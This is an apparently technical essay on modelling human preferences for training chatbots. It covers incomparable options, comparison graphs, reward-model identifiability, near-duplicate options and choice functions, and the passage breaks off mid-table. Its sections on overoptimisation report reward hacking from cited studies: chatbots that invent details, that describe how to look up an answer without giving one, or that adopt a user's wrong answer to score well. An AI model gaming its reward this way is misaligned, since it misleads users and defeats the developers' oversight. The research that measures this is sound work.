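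People put off decisions for two reasons. Drago and colleagues cite an experiment by Tversky and Shafir, in which people deferred more often as the conflict between the options grew, and one by Dhar, in which people also deferred when the options were similarly attractive. A tie model accounts for only the second reason, while Drago and colleagues' multi-objective Bradley-Terry model accounts for both.

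A rater may give four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The model gives every option $d$ utilities, one for each objective, such as thoroughness and ease of reading. Let $\delta_i$ be the first option's lead on objective $i$, and $\bar\delta$ the average of these leads. Each answer gets a score:

$$S_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad S_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad S_{\text{equal}} = \alpha$$

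$$S_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta$$

The probability of an answer is $e$ to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four answers. The square root measures how unevenly the leads are spread over the objectives. It is zero when the first option leads by the same amount on every objective, and large when it is far ahead on one and far behind on another. The number $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the rater is to this conflict, $\alpha$ sets how readily she answers "equally good" in general, and $\beta$ does the same for "incomparable". With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's. Removing "equally good" as well gives the Bradley-Terry model.

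This example uses two objectives, with $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$. If the first option leads by 2 on one objective and trails by 2 on the other, the leads sum to zero and the square root is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83. The four scores are then 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.83, which makes "incomparable" 82 per cent likely. If the first option leads by 2 on both objectives, the scores are 2, −2, 0.5 and 0, and "first better" is 73 per cent likely.

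| Leads | $\gamma$ | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 31% | 4% | 19% | 46% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.5 | 40% | 5% | 24% | 30% |

Drago and colleagues require the model to behave sensibly in extreme cases. "First better" should be the most likely answer when the first option is far ahead on everything, "equally good" when the options are level on everything, and "incomparable" when each is far ahead on something. They prove that the model meets these requirements if

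$$\alpha > 0 \geq \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma > \frac{(d-2)\sqrt{d}}{4\sqrt{d-1}}$$

The lower limit for $\gamma$ is 0 with two objectives and about 0.31 with three, so the values in the example satisfy both conditions.

The fourth row of the table shows why this isn't enough. The first option is better on one objective and no worse on the other, yet "incomparable" is the most likely answer. A larger lead makes that answer even more likely, and with leads of 8 and 0 its probability is 84 per cent. To prevent this, $\gamma$ must also be below $\frac{\sqrt{d}}{2\sqrt{d-1}}$, which is 0.71 for two objectives and 0.61 for three. With four or more objectives, no value of $\gamma$ satisfies both limits.

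With two objectives, the upper limit has a simple interpretation. If $\beta = 0$, "first better" scores above "incomparable" exactly when the first option has the higher weighted total for every weight on the first objective between

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is the rule from the multi-utility theorem. Here $\gamma$ sets the range of weights on which the utilities must agree. At the upper limit of $\gamma$, the range runs from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 1$, it runs from −0.21 to 1.21, so it includes negative weights, under which an improvement counts as a loss.

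The model can represent the rater whom the tie models could not. Suppose we multiply the earlier scores for the headache answers by 4, so that small improvements count for more, and let $\gamma = 0.25$, which corresponds to weights between 0.32 and 0.68. A then scores 32 for thoroughness and 12 for ease of reading, A+ scores 32 and 16, A++ scores 40 and 16, and B scores 16 and 32. The model gives a 66 per cent chance that she prefers A+ to A and a 90 per cent chance that she prefers A++ to A+. It gives at least a 95 per cent chance of "incomparable" when B is compared with any of the other three.

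### Why these models are harder to fit

The loss of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model is convex (bowl-shaped) in the score differences. If the scores are a linear function of known features, a method that keeps moving downhill therefore can't get stuck above the lowest loss. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss.

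The loss for an "incomparable" answer isn't convex. In the example with $\gamma = 1$, leads of 2 and −2 explain the answer well, with a loss of 0.20, and so do leads of −2 and 2. Leads of 0 and 0 are halfway between them and have a loss of 1.54, but a convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Training may therefore stop at a poor explanation because every small change makes it worse. This is less of a change for developers who use large neural networks, since their training problem isn't convex even with a single score.

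Drago and colleagues also bound the divergence between the true and fitted probabilities of the four answers when utilities are linear in $k$ known features. For the best possible fit to $N$ comparisons, the bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. It grows in proportion to $k$ and to $d^{3/2}$. If training stops at a fit that is only locally best, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data. This term is proportional to how often the rater says "incomparable", the answer that makes the model worth using. With two objectives, a developer can avoid the extra term by solving a finite series of convex problems, but finding an efficient method for three is an open question.

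Choosing the number of objectives is also difficult. Drago and colleagues assume that the developer knows the number, but suggest that a developer who doesn't could try several and keep the one that best predicts held-out answers. Finding the smallest number that reproduces a given partial order exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. Even deciding whether three objectives are enough is NP-complete, and so is probably just as intractable for large sets of options.

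Even with perfect data, the answers don't fully determine the utilities. They determine the sum of each option's utilities, up to an added constant, as in any Bradley-Terry model. But a developer can scale up the differences between objectives and reduce $\gamma$ to match without changing any probability. For example, if one option leads another by 2 on one objective and 0 on the other, with $\gamma = 1$, the model predicts the same answers as it would with leads of 3 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.5$. The leading option is at least as good on both objectives in the first case, but the objectives conflict in the second.

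Drago and colleagues deal with this by fixing $\gamma$ in advance. With two objectives and sufficiently varied comparisons, the only remaining ambiguity is which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers equally well. For example, leads of 3, 0 and 0 have the same sum and spread as leads of −1, 2 and 2, so the model gives them identical probabilities whatever $\gamma$ is. The answers may show that a rater sees a conflict without showing which objectives conflict, or even that the option ahead overall is worse on any objective.

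One way to resolve this is to ask raters about each objective separately, as Dai and colleagues did in 2024 for helpfulness and harmlessness. A rater who says that A is more thorough and B is easier to read has identified the conflict herself. This requires more questions per pair, and the developer has to choose the objectives beforehand.

Drago and colleagues tested the model only on a simulated rater. An agent moved for 20 steps on a five-by-five grid, where it could earn rewards for reaching a target cell in one corner and for staying near the top row. The rater compared 5,000 pairs of paths, answering exactly as the model assumes, and the learner was given the rater's $\gamma$. On average over ten runs, the learner recovered the target reward almost exactly and the general pattern of the top-row reward. With a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared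 in the learned values of the other two rewards, as the theory predicts.

The model treats "incomparable" as a sign of conflict, but real raters also tick it when a question is unclear or they are tired. This test leaves out such responses. If raters give them equally often on all pairs, $\beta$ can absorb some of the effect. But if they give them mostly on long answers, the fitted model may show a conflict involving length that the raters don't have.

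### Models that compare two answers directly

A pairwise preference model takes two answers together and returns the probability that a rater would choose the first, without having to score each answer separately. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) consider the main weakness of score-based models to be that they impose transitivity, since human feedback may contain cycles. A pairwise model can represent these cycles. If its output depends only on the difference between two scores, however, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* points out.

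If a preference model doesn't produce scores, a developer can't simply train a chatbot to earn high ones. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) treat the problem as a game between two chatbots, each trained to give the answer that the preference model favours. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time. If three answers beat each other in a circle with equal strength, the equilibrium is to give each one a third of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* also trains without a single reward function, but represents the preferences as a network of weighted links between answers.

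A pairwise model exactly fits the previous section's rater, who tossed a coin whenever B was an option, which no set of scores could do. The equilibrium is also sensible. If we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it never gives A, because a rival could beat it by giving A+. Any mixture of A+ and B is an equilibrium, so those two stay unranked.

The model still returns a probability for every pair, and 50 per cent could mean a tie, a conflict or a disagreement between raters. Any other probability doesn't show that a rater could rank the pair either. The rater who drew a new weight for each question picked A over B 29 per cent of the time, which a pairwise model would record as a moderate preference for B. Munos and colleagues compared their trained chatbots by estimating each preference rate from 1,000 pairwise comparisons, to within about 3 percentage points. These rates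 show which chatbot the preference model favours, but not how many of the comparisons a person would have declined to make.

Training on differences between responses also doesn't avoid a complete ranking by itself. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to predict the difference in reward between two responses. The basic method takes those differences from a reward function that gives each response one number, so it inherits that function's ranking, although Gao and colleagues say they can extend the method to intransitive preferences.

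A developer with enough "cannot compare" answers could give a pairwise network one output for each answer on the form. Such a network could represent any pattern of unranked pairs, but nothing would keep its outputs consistent. It might predict that A+ is preferred to A and A to C, but that A+ and C are incomparable. The multi-objective model rules this out when $\beta = 0$, because its most likely preferences are transitive.

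### Interval scores and models that abstain

Another approach keeps a single scale but gives each option a range on it. The model ranks A above B only if the bottom of A's range is above the top of B's, and leaves the pair unranked if the ranges overlap. A wide range for B can overlap with the ranges of A, A+ and A++ even if those three ranges don't overlap with each other, so this approach can represent the rater whom the tie models couldn't.

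Models that give each answer a range fail when both answers have improved versions. Let A+ and B+ be clear improvements on A and B, and suppose the rater can't rank either version of A against either version of B. The range of B+ lies wholly above that of B. The range of B overlaps with that of A+, which lies wholly above that of A. The range of B+ must therefore lie wholly above that of A, so the model ranks B+ above A even though the rater can't rank them. A model with two utilities can represent this case, because each answer can improve on one objective and still trail on the other.

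*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a related model, which gives each response a probability distribution over quality instead of one number. The chance that a rater prefers one response is the chance that a random draw from its distribution exceeds a random draw from the other's. The model gives a probability for every pair, but that probability can be close to 50 per cent when one of the distributions is wide. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and the distributions are approximately normal. A and A+ have averages of 50 and 52, each with a standard deviation of 1.1, and B has an average of 51 with a standard deviation of 20. A+ then beats A 90 per cent of the time, but beats B only 52 per cent of the time.

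This model has the same weakness as intervals. If B+ is 2 points better than B and just as spread out, the model gives it only a 53 per cent chance of beating B, however obvious the improvement is to a rater. The model draws the two qualities independently, so it can't represent that B and B+ share whatever makes them hard to place. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses richer answers differently, fitting scores to grades such as "significantly better" and "negligibly better" so that larger differences in score go with stronger preferences. It still ranks every pair, because it gives each response a single score.

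Other models decline to predict when they are uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates a curve with a band of uncertainty around it. In its example with one utility, the bands are wide after 8 comparisons and narrower after 30. A developer could have the model abstain on any pair whose order the bands leave in doubt. Drago and colleagues warn against confusing this with incomparability. A model abstains because it lacks information, and more comparisons may resolve its doubt. If a rater can't rank A against B, more comparisons would only make the model more certain of that.

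The same paper shows how to keep the two apart by learning several utilities, each with its own band. In one simulation, a person had two utilities and kept both options whenever each was better on one of them. She rejected an option with utilities of 7.25 and 1.79 in favour of one with 9.47 and 3.05, but kept that second option alongside one with 9.1 and 8.88. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the model recovered both utilities up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. The simulated person made no errors. The example also assumed that no two options were exactly equal, so it didn't test whether the model could separate ties from conflicts.

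An abstaining model can also abstain too often. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models partial orders over 100 items and asked about pairs of them. When "unknown" was one of the answer choices, a model sometimes picked it even though a chain of stated preferences settled the pair. Such an abstention shows only that the model failed to follow the chain.

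The table compares the main kinds of model.

| Model | Possible outputs for a pair | When it leaves a pair unranked | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | A or B | never | no ties, gaps or cycles |
| One score fitted to graded answers | A or B, with a strength | never | as for Bradley-Terry |
| Rao-Kupper or Davidson | A, B or tie | when the scores are close | can't keep B unranked through repeated clear improvements to A |
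| Distribution of scores | A or B | never | an even split may reflect uncertainty, a tie or a gap |
| Interval scores | A, B or unranked | when the ranges overlap | can't represent gaps between two answers and improved versions of both |
| Pairwise model | A or B | never | may contain cycles, and an even split has several meanings |
| Abstaining model | A, B or no prediction | when it is too uncertain | its gaps reflect missing information, which may have nothing to do with the rater's preferences |
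| Multi-objective Bradley-Terry | A, B, equally good or incomparable | when objectives conflict | someone must choose the number of objectives, and different utilities can explain the same answers |

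## Scoring options that nobody compared

Suppose raters compared option a only with b, and option c only with d. They chose a over b 73 per cent of the time, and c over d equally often. In the Bradley-Terry model, a must then score 1 more than b, and c 1 more than d. Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for a, b, c and d meet both conditions, but so do 1, 0, 11 and 10. Under the first set, raters would be equally likely to choose a or c, while under the second they would almost certainly choose c. More comparisons of a with b, or of c with d, would never show which set is right.

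A reward model still gives all four options a score, so something other than the raters' answers decides the order of a and c.

### The comparison graph

The comparison graph links each pair of options that raters compared. Here, a and b form one piece, and c and d form another. Fang and colleagues note that ranking all the options requires a connected graph, meaning one with a path between any two points. Each extra piece adds a constant to the scores that the answers don't determine. Comparing b with c would determine it here. If raters split evenly on that pair, b and c have equal scores, which puts a 1 point above c.

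Scores may be unusable even when comparisons connect all the options. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Ford that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however we divide the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other. An option that has never lost violates this condition, and raising its score always improves the fit. If developers ask about a pair only once, the chosen answer has never lost, and separate scores for the two answers would grow further apart without limit. Penalizing large scores or ending training early keeps the gap finite, but its size then depends on the penalty or the stopping point.

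Long chains of comparisons also give poor estimates. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in the score gap between any two options i and j by a multiple of

$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\,\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, and $\lambda_2$, the spectral gap, is small when only a few links join large parts of the graph. $R_{ij}$ is the electrical resistance there would be between i and j if every comparison were a one-ohm resistor. Twenty comparisons of one pair act like twenty resistors in parallel, which gives 0.05 ohms. For options of nearly equal quality, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about $2\sqrt{R_{ij}}$, or 0.45 here. If i and j are ten links apart, with twenty comparisons on each link, the resistance is 0.5 ohms and the standard error is 1.4. Adding a second, separate chain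 like this one would halve the resistance and reduce the standard error to 1.0.

Han and colleagues also show that as the number of options grows, the share of pairs that raters need to see can shrink towards zero, even if some options come up far more often than others. This helps with ranking tennis players or whole language models, each of which appears in many comparisons. But a single response from a language model often appears in only one. In a dataset of 100,000 such comparisons, there are 200,000 responses and nothing links one pair to another, so the theorem doesn't apply.

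### A constant for every prompt

Even when raters see the same response many times, they usually compare it only with other responses to the same prompt. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and add to it any number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$\big[r(x, y) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y') + c(x)\big] = r(x, y) - r(x, y')$$

Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences between those responses nor the training loss, because the number cancels out. A dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore leaves 10,000 such constants undetermined. If an answer to a question about headaches scores 3 and a poem about a goldfish scores 2, comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't show that the answer is better at its job than the poem.

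The constant added to each prompt's scores doesn't matter when a developer only picks among responses to one prompt. It also doesn't affect the ideally trained chatbot, because the odds between two of its answers depend only on the difference in their scores. It matters if a developer keeps every training example that scores above 2, or sends every answer that scores below 0 to a human for review. Subtracting the average score of the starting model's responses to the same prompt removes the constant. The result measures how much better a response is than the starting model's typical response to that prompt, but not whether the typical response is good.

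### What the network supplies

A reward model can score new text because it uses the same network for every prompt and response. The network turns a text into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training on comparisons adjusts the weights, which then apply to any text.

Shared features can stand in for missing links. Suppose only thoroughness and ease of reading matter, and the four options have these features:

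| Option | Thoroughness | Ease of reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Option a scores 1 point higher than option b and has 1 more point of thoroughness, so thoroughness has a weight of 1. Option c scores 1 point higher than option d and has 2 more points of ease, so ease has a weight of 0.5. With these weights, option a scores half a point higher than option c, although no path in the graph connects them.

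This inference is justified if the features cover everything that matters to the raters, the weights are the same for all the options, and the compared pairs differed on every feature that separates the new pair. If c and d had also differed only in thoroughness, the network would still give ease some weight, but the answers would not have determined it. When training adjusts only the last layer, each step changes the weights only in the directions in which compared pairs differ. A weight on a feature that never differed therefore keeps its starting value, usually a small random number or zero, unless a penalty shrinks it. Training the whole network also changes the features, so this rule no longer holds, but the comparisons still provide no evidence about how much a feature that never differed matters to the raters.

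Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset covers the responses that a developer wants to score. They consider any two scoring functions, $f$ and $g$, that the network could represent, and find the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{average squared difference between their score gaps on the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ among target responses to the same prompt}}$$

They call this minimum the connectivity degree. If it is zero because some $f$ and $g$ agree on every compared pair but differ on the target responses, the comparisons can't distinguish between two rankings of those responses. When each option has its own score, the measure reduces to the spectral gap of the comparison graph.

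To try it on real data, they trained four versions of a last layer on fixed features from a Llama model, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They tested all four on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
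| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |

Training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, and the two datasets that focus on safety did worst. Connectivity explains only part of this. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity but comes second in accuracy, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its smaller score gaps. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

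### Why optimisation makes it worse

An accuracy of 74 per cent is an average over ordinary pairs, so it may not be good enough for a developer who uses the scores to find the best response. In best-of-n selection, a chatbot writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This favours responses that the reward model overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

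| Output | How often the chatbot writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If we draw two different outputs at random, this reward model ranks them correctly 92 per cent of the time, because output 3 is rare. With best-of-n selection, the average score keeps rising as $n$ grows, but average quality rises from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 at $n = 4$ and then falls, because the reward model selects output 3 whenever it is drawn. From $n = 19$ the selected output is worse on average than a random one, and at $n = 100$ its average quality is 0.47.

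Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised a chatbot against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score followed

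$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection moves the chatbot's output from its starting distribution (it is the square root of the KL divergence). The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. They chose the formula on results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$.

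Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, choosing the response with the highest score partly selects for lucky noise. When the noise and the true values are both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of a selected response's lead in score is real, on average. This noise reduces the gain but can't turn it into a loss. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the compared responses, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

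Training the proxies on more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation.

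### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

How much optimisation can a given number of comparisons support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a model in which every response has an independent true value, so that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the data. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

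where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true values, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, and only more data can. More data raises it very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent.

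In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The best gold score on 128 new prompts grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained at least 95 per cent of the variation, rounded to the nearest percentage point. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well.

Each response in the training data appeared in only one pair, so the comparison graph consisted of isolated links. The proxies still selected better responses to prompts outside the training data, which must have been due to shared features. The theory accounts for this effect only through the number $p$. Its formula can therefore fit well even though its assumption of independent values is wrong. Aouad and colleagues describe their evidence as an analogy with a simple selection problem.

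Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the share of the gain in proxy score that had no matching gain in gold score. If reinforcement learning raises the proxy score by 1 standard deviation and the gold score by 0.5, the share is 50 per cent. In their main experiments, with chatbots of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the share was between 41 and 66 per cent by the end of training. Gold scores levelled off and did not fall much. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their runs.

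Papers that propose new reward models also report overoptimisation in the standard one. In a best-of-n test of three reward models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model gave its selected responses the highest scores, but the gold model gave those responses the lowest. *APLOT* (2025) reports that its method kept improving gold scores across the whole tested range on 300 unfamiliar prompts. Both papers test their own methods against rivals, so independent tests would be more convincing.

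In all these experiments, the gold model is a reward model, so it ranks every response completely. The experiments can therefore show how far one complete ranking departs from another, but not how often optimisation ends on a response that people couldn't rank against the alternatives. Gao and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap when they say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want.

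### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Wang and colleagues also show how much two reward models can differ outside their training data. They trained one from a Qwen model and one from a Llama model on the same pool of comparisons, giving the Qwen version fewer pairs so that both reached 79.8 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs. They then used each reward model to train two chatbots, and asked the chatbots ordinary factual questions and questions about nonexistent studies, towns and other things.

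| Chatbot | Reward model used | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | none | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The chatbots already invented a great deal before any reward model was involved, and the Qwen reward model made this somewhat worse. The Llama reward model had a much larger effect. It gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent, and the chatbots learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the accuracy figures.

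Editing a response can also show what its score depends on. Wang and colleagues removed one habit at a time from the trained chatbots' responses and left the rest unchanged. For the Qwen chatbot trained on the Qwen reward model, removing the formatting cut 35 per cent of the gain that the gold score didn't match. Under the Llama reward model, it cut at most 4 per cent. Scores can also stay high when they should fall. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites work by Bamba and others showing that fluent but corrupted steps could keep a high reward from models that grade reasoning step by step.

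### What disagreement detects

A developer can train several reward models and distrust the scores on which they disagree. The developer must compare the models on the difference between two responses' scores, because each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. If one model scores two responses 3 and 1 and another scores them 13 and 11, the models agree completely about the pair, because both differences are 2.

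Disagreement between models is a useful sign of missing data. When the comparisons don't determine the weight on some feature, models trained from different random starting weights will end up weighting it differently, so their score gaps will differ for any two options that differ in that feature. Comparing the two reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiment would have given this warning. On responses from the Qwen chatbot before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model scored invented details at least about half a standard deviation above honest uncertainty, while the Llama reward model scored them about the same.

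But models can agree without evidence. If the last layer of every model starts at zero, all the models keep a weight of zero on any feature that never differed in the comparisons. Models that start from the same pretrained network also share its features. Wang and colleagues cite two studies by Gleave and Irving and by Eisenstein and others that found correlated errors in reward models with shared pretraining.

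Different pretraining doesn't always help either. Wang and colleagues asked factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Both reward models scored responses that adopted the wrong answer about the same as responses that didn't, while the gold score was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower for the responses that adopted it. Checking the responses against the facts would have exposed this error, but comparing the two reward models would not, because they both made it.

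Agreement between models is equally weak evidence that the raters' preferences have no gaps. If raters had to choose between two answers they couldn't rank, and most chose the longer one, every model trained on their choices may learn to favour length. The models will then agree on a preference that no rater holds.

### Near-duplicate options

The scores also depend on which options a developer happened to include. Suppose 20 raters compare three descriptions of Paris, one about art, one about romance and one about food. Each rater has a complete ranking:

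- 8 raters put art first, then romance, then food.
- 3 put romance first, then art, then food.
- 5 put romance first, then food, then art.
- 4 put food first, then art, then romance.

If the developer compares every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the descriptions by their average win rate. Suppose the developer then adds a second description about art that differs from the old one by one synonym, and raters split evenly between the two.

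| Description | Average win rate with three options | With a near-copy of art |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Art | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Food | 32.5% | 36.7% |

Adding a second option about art moves art ahead of romance into first place, although no rater has changed her mind. Romance loses to art more often than it loses to food, so the extra art option lowers romance's average. This changes the ranking because each option gets a single score to represent raters who disagree, and those scores do not fit every choice rate exactly. If they did, adding a copy would change nothing.

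Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard fit, with a small penalty on large scores, is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They also produced the effect with a real network. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of rater who valued food, art and romance differently. Romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest after they added near-copies.

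Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each option by the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other option in the data. In their example of three points in a square, the corner (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a point at (0.9, 1) raises the combined weight of the two neighbours to only 0.42. They prove that the weighted fit changes only slightly when someone adds a close enough copy, and in the Paris test the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same.

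The guarantee depends on a distance measure that places texts close together only if every rater values them nearly equally. Ordinary similarity measures may not do this. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" differ by only one word, and a method that treats them as copies would give too little weight to a difference that could kill someone. Procaccia and colleagues say that they built the Paris case to show the problem, and that it doesn't indicate how common near-duplicates are in practice.

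### Options the person never considered

A model can also learn the wrong preference from a choice when the developer is mistaken about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

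The robot uses the usual rule for a noisy choice from a set $C$, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options:

$$P(\text{chooses } c) = \frac{e^{\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\,r(c')}}$$

Suppose the robot starts out undecided between two theories. On one, the flashy packet is worth 2 points more to her than the cheap packet, and on the other, it is worth 2 points less. If $C$ contains both packets, her choice of the flashy one has a probability of 88 per cent on the first theory and 12 per cent on the second, so the robot becomes 88 per cent sure that she prefers it. If $C$ contains only the flashy packet, her choice is certain on both theories, and the robot should remain undecided.

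Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in simulated grids where a person shows a robot a route. In one test, the person considered only routes that reached the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot wrongly assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It drew badly wrong conclusions about what she valued and then performed worse than it would have with the correct set of routes.

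Many mistakes did no harm. When the researchers drew the two sets at random, the median loss was zero for every type of mistake. They also prove that the average loss is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped and the person would choose the same option from either. Swapping the sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. The worst results came when only the robot had the best option in mind and each side also had options the other lacked. In extreme cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

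A form that shows two responses avoids most of this, provided that the rater reads both. The problem returns when developers turn other behaviour into comparisons. If a user reads three of ten suggestions and clicks one of them, recording the click as nine wins includes seven over suggestions that the user never read. A ranked list has the same problem if the rater never weighed the items near the bottom. Developers can keep only the comparisons with options that evidence shows the person looked at, but they have to identify those options correctly. In the random simulations, leaving out options that the person had considered tended to make the robot overconfident, and adding options that she hadn't considered tended to make it underconfident.

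## Choosing when some options are unranked

A chatbot has to send the person with the headache some answer, even if raters can't rank the candidates. A system can act without a complete ranking as long as it has a rule that always produces a choice. It can pick one answer out of a thousand without ordering most of the pairs.

### Rules that always produce a choice

Decision theorists describe choosing with a choice function, $C$, which takes a menu of options and returns those that a person would accept. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe two such functions for a person with several utilities. The first returns every unbeaten option, where an option beats another if it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. The second returns every option that scores highest on at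 least one utility.

Suppose the menu contains the four headache answers and a middling answer M.

| Answer | Thoroughness | Ease of reading | Unbeaten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 8 | 4 | yes |
| A | 8 | 3 | no, A+ beats it |
| B | 4 | 8 | yes |
| C | 1 | 2 | no, all the others beat it |
| M | 5 | 5 | yes |

The stricter function drops M because M comes first on neither quality. It would also drop an answer that scored 7 on both, which many people would consider the best. It would keep A, which ties with A+ on thoroughness, unless we break such ties by ease of reading.

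Both functions have a convenient property called path independence. For any menus $X$ and $Y$,

$$C(X \cup Y) = C\big(C(X) \cup Y\big)$$

A system can therefore compare a thousand answers in batches, carry the survivors forward, and end up with the same set as if it had compared them all at once. That set may still contain several answers, so the system needs another rule to choose among them.

| Rule | Result for the headache answers | Main drawback |
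|---|---|---|
| Pick any unbeaten option | A+, B or M | The same question can get different answers |
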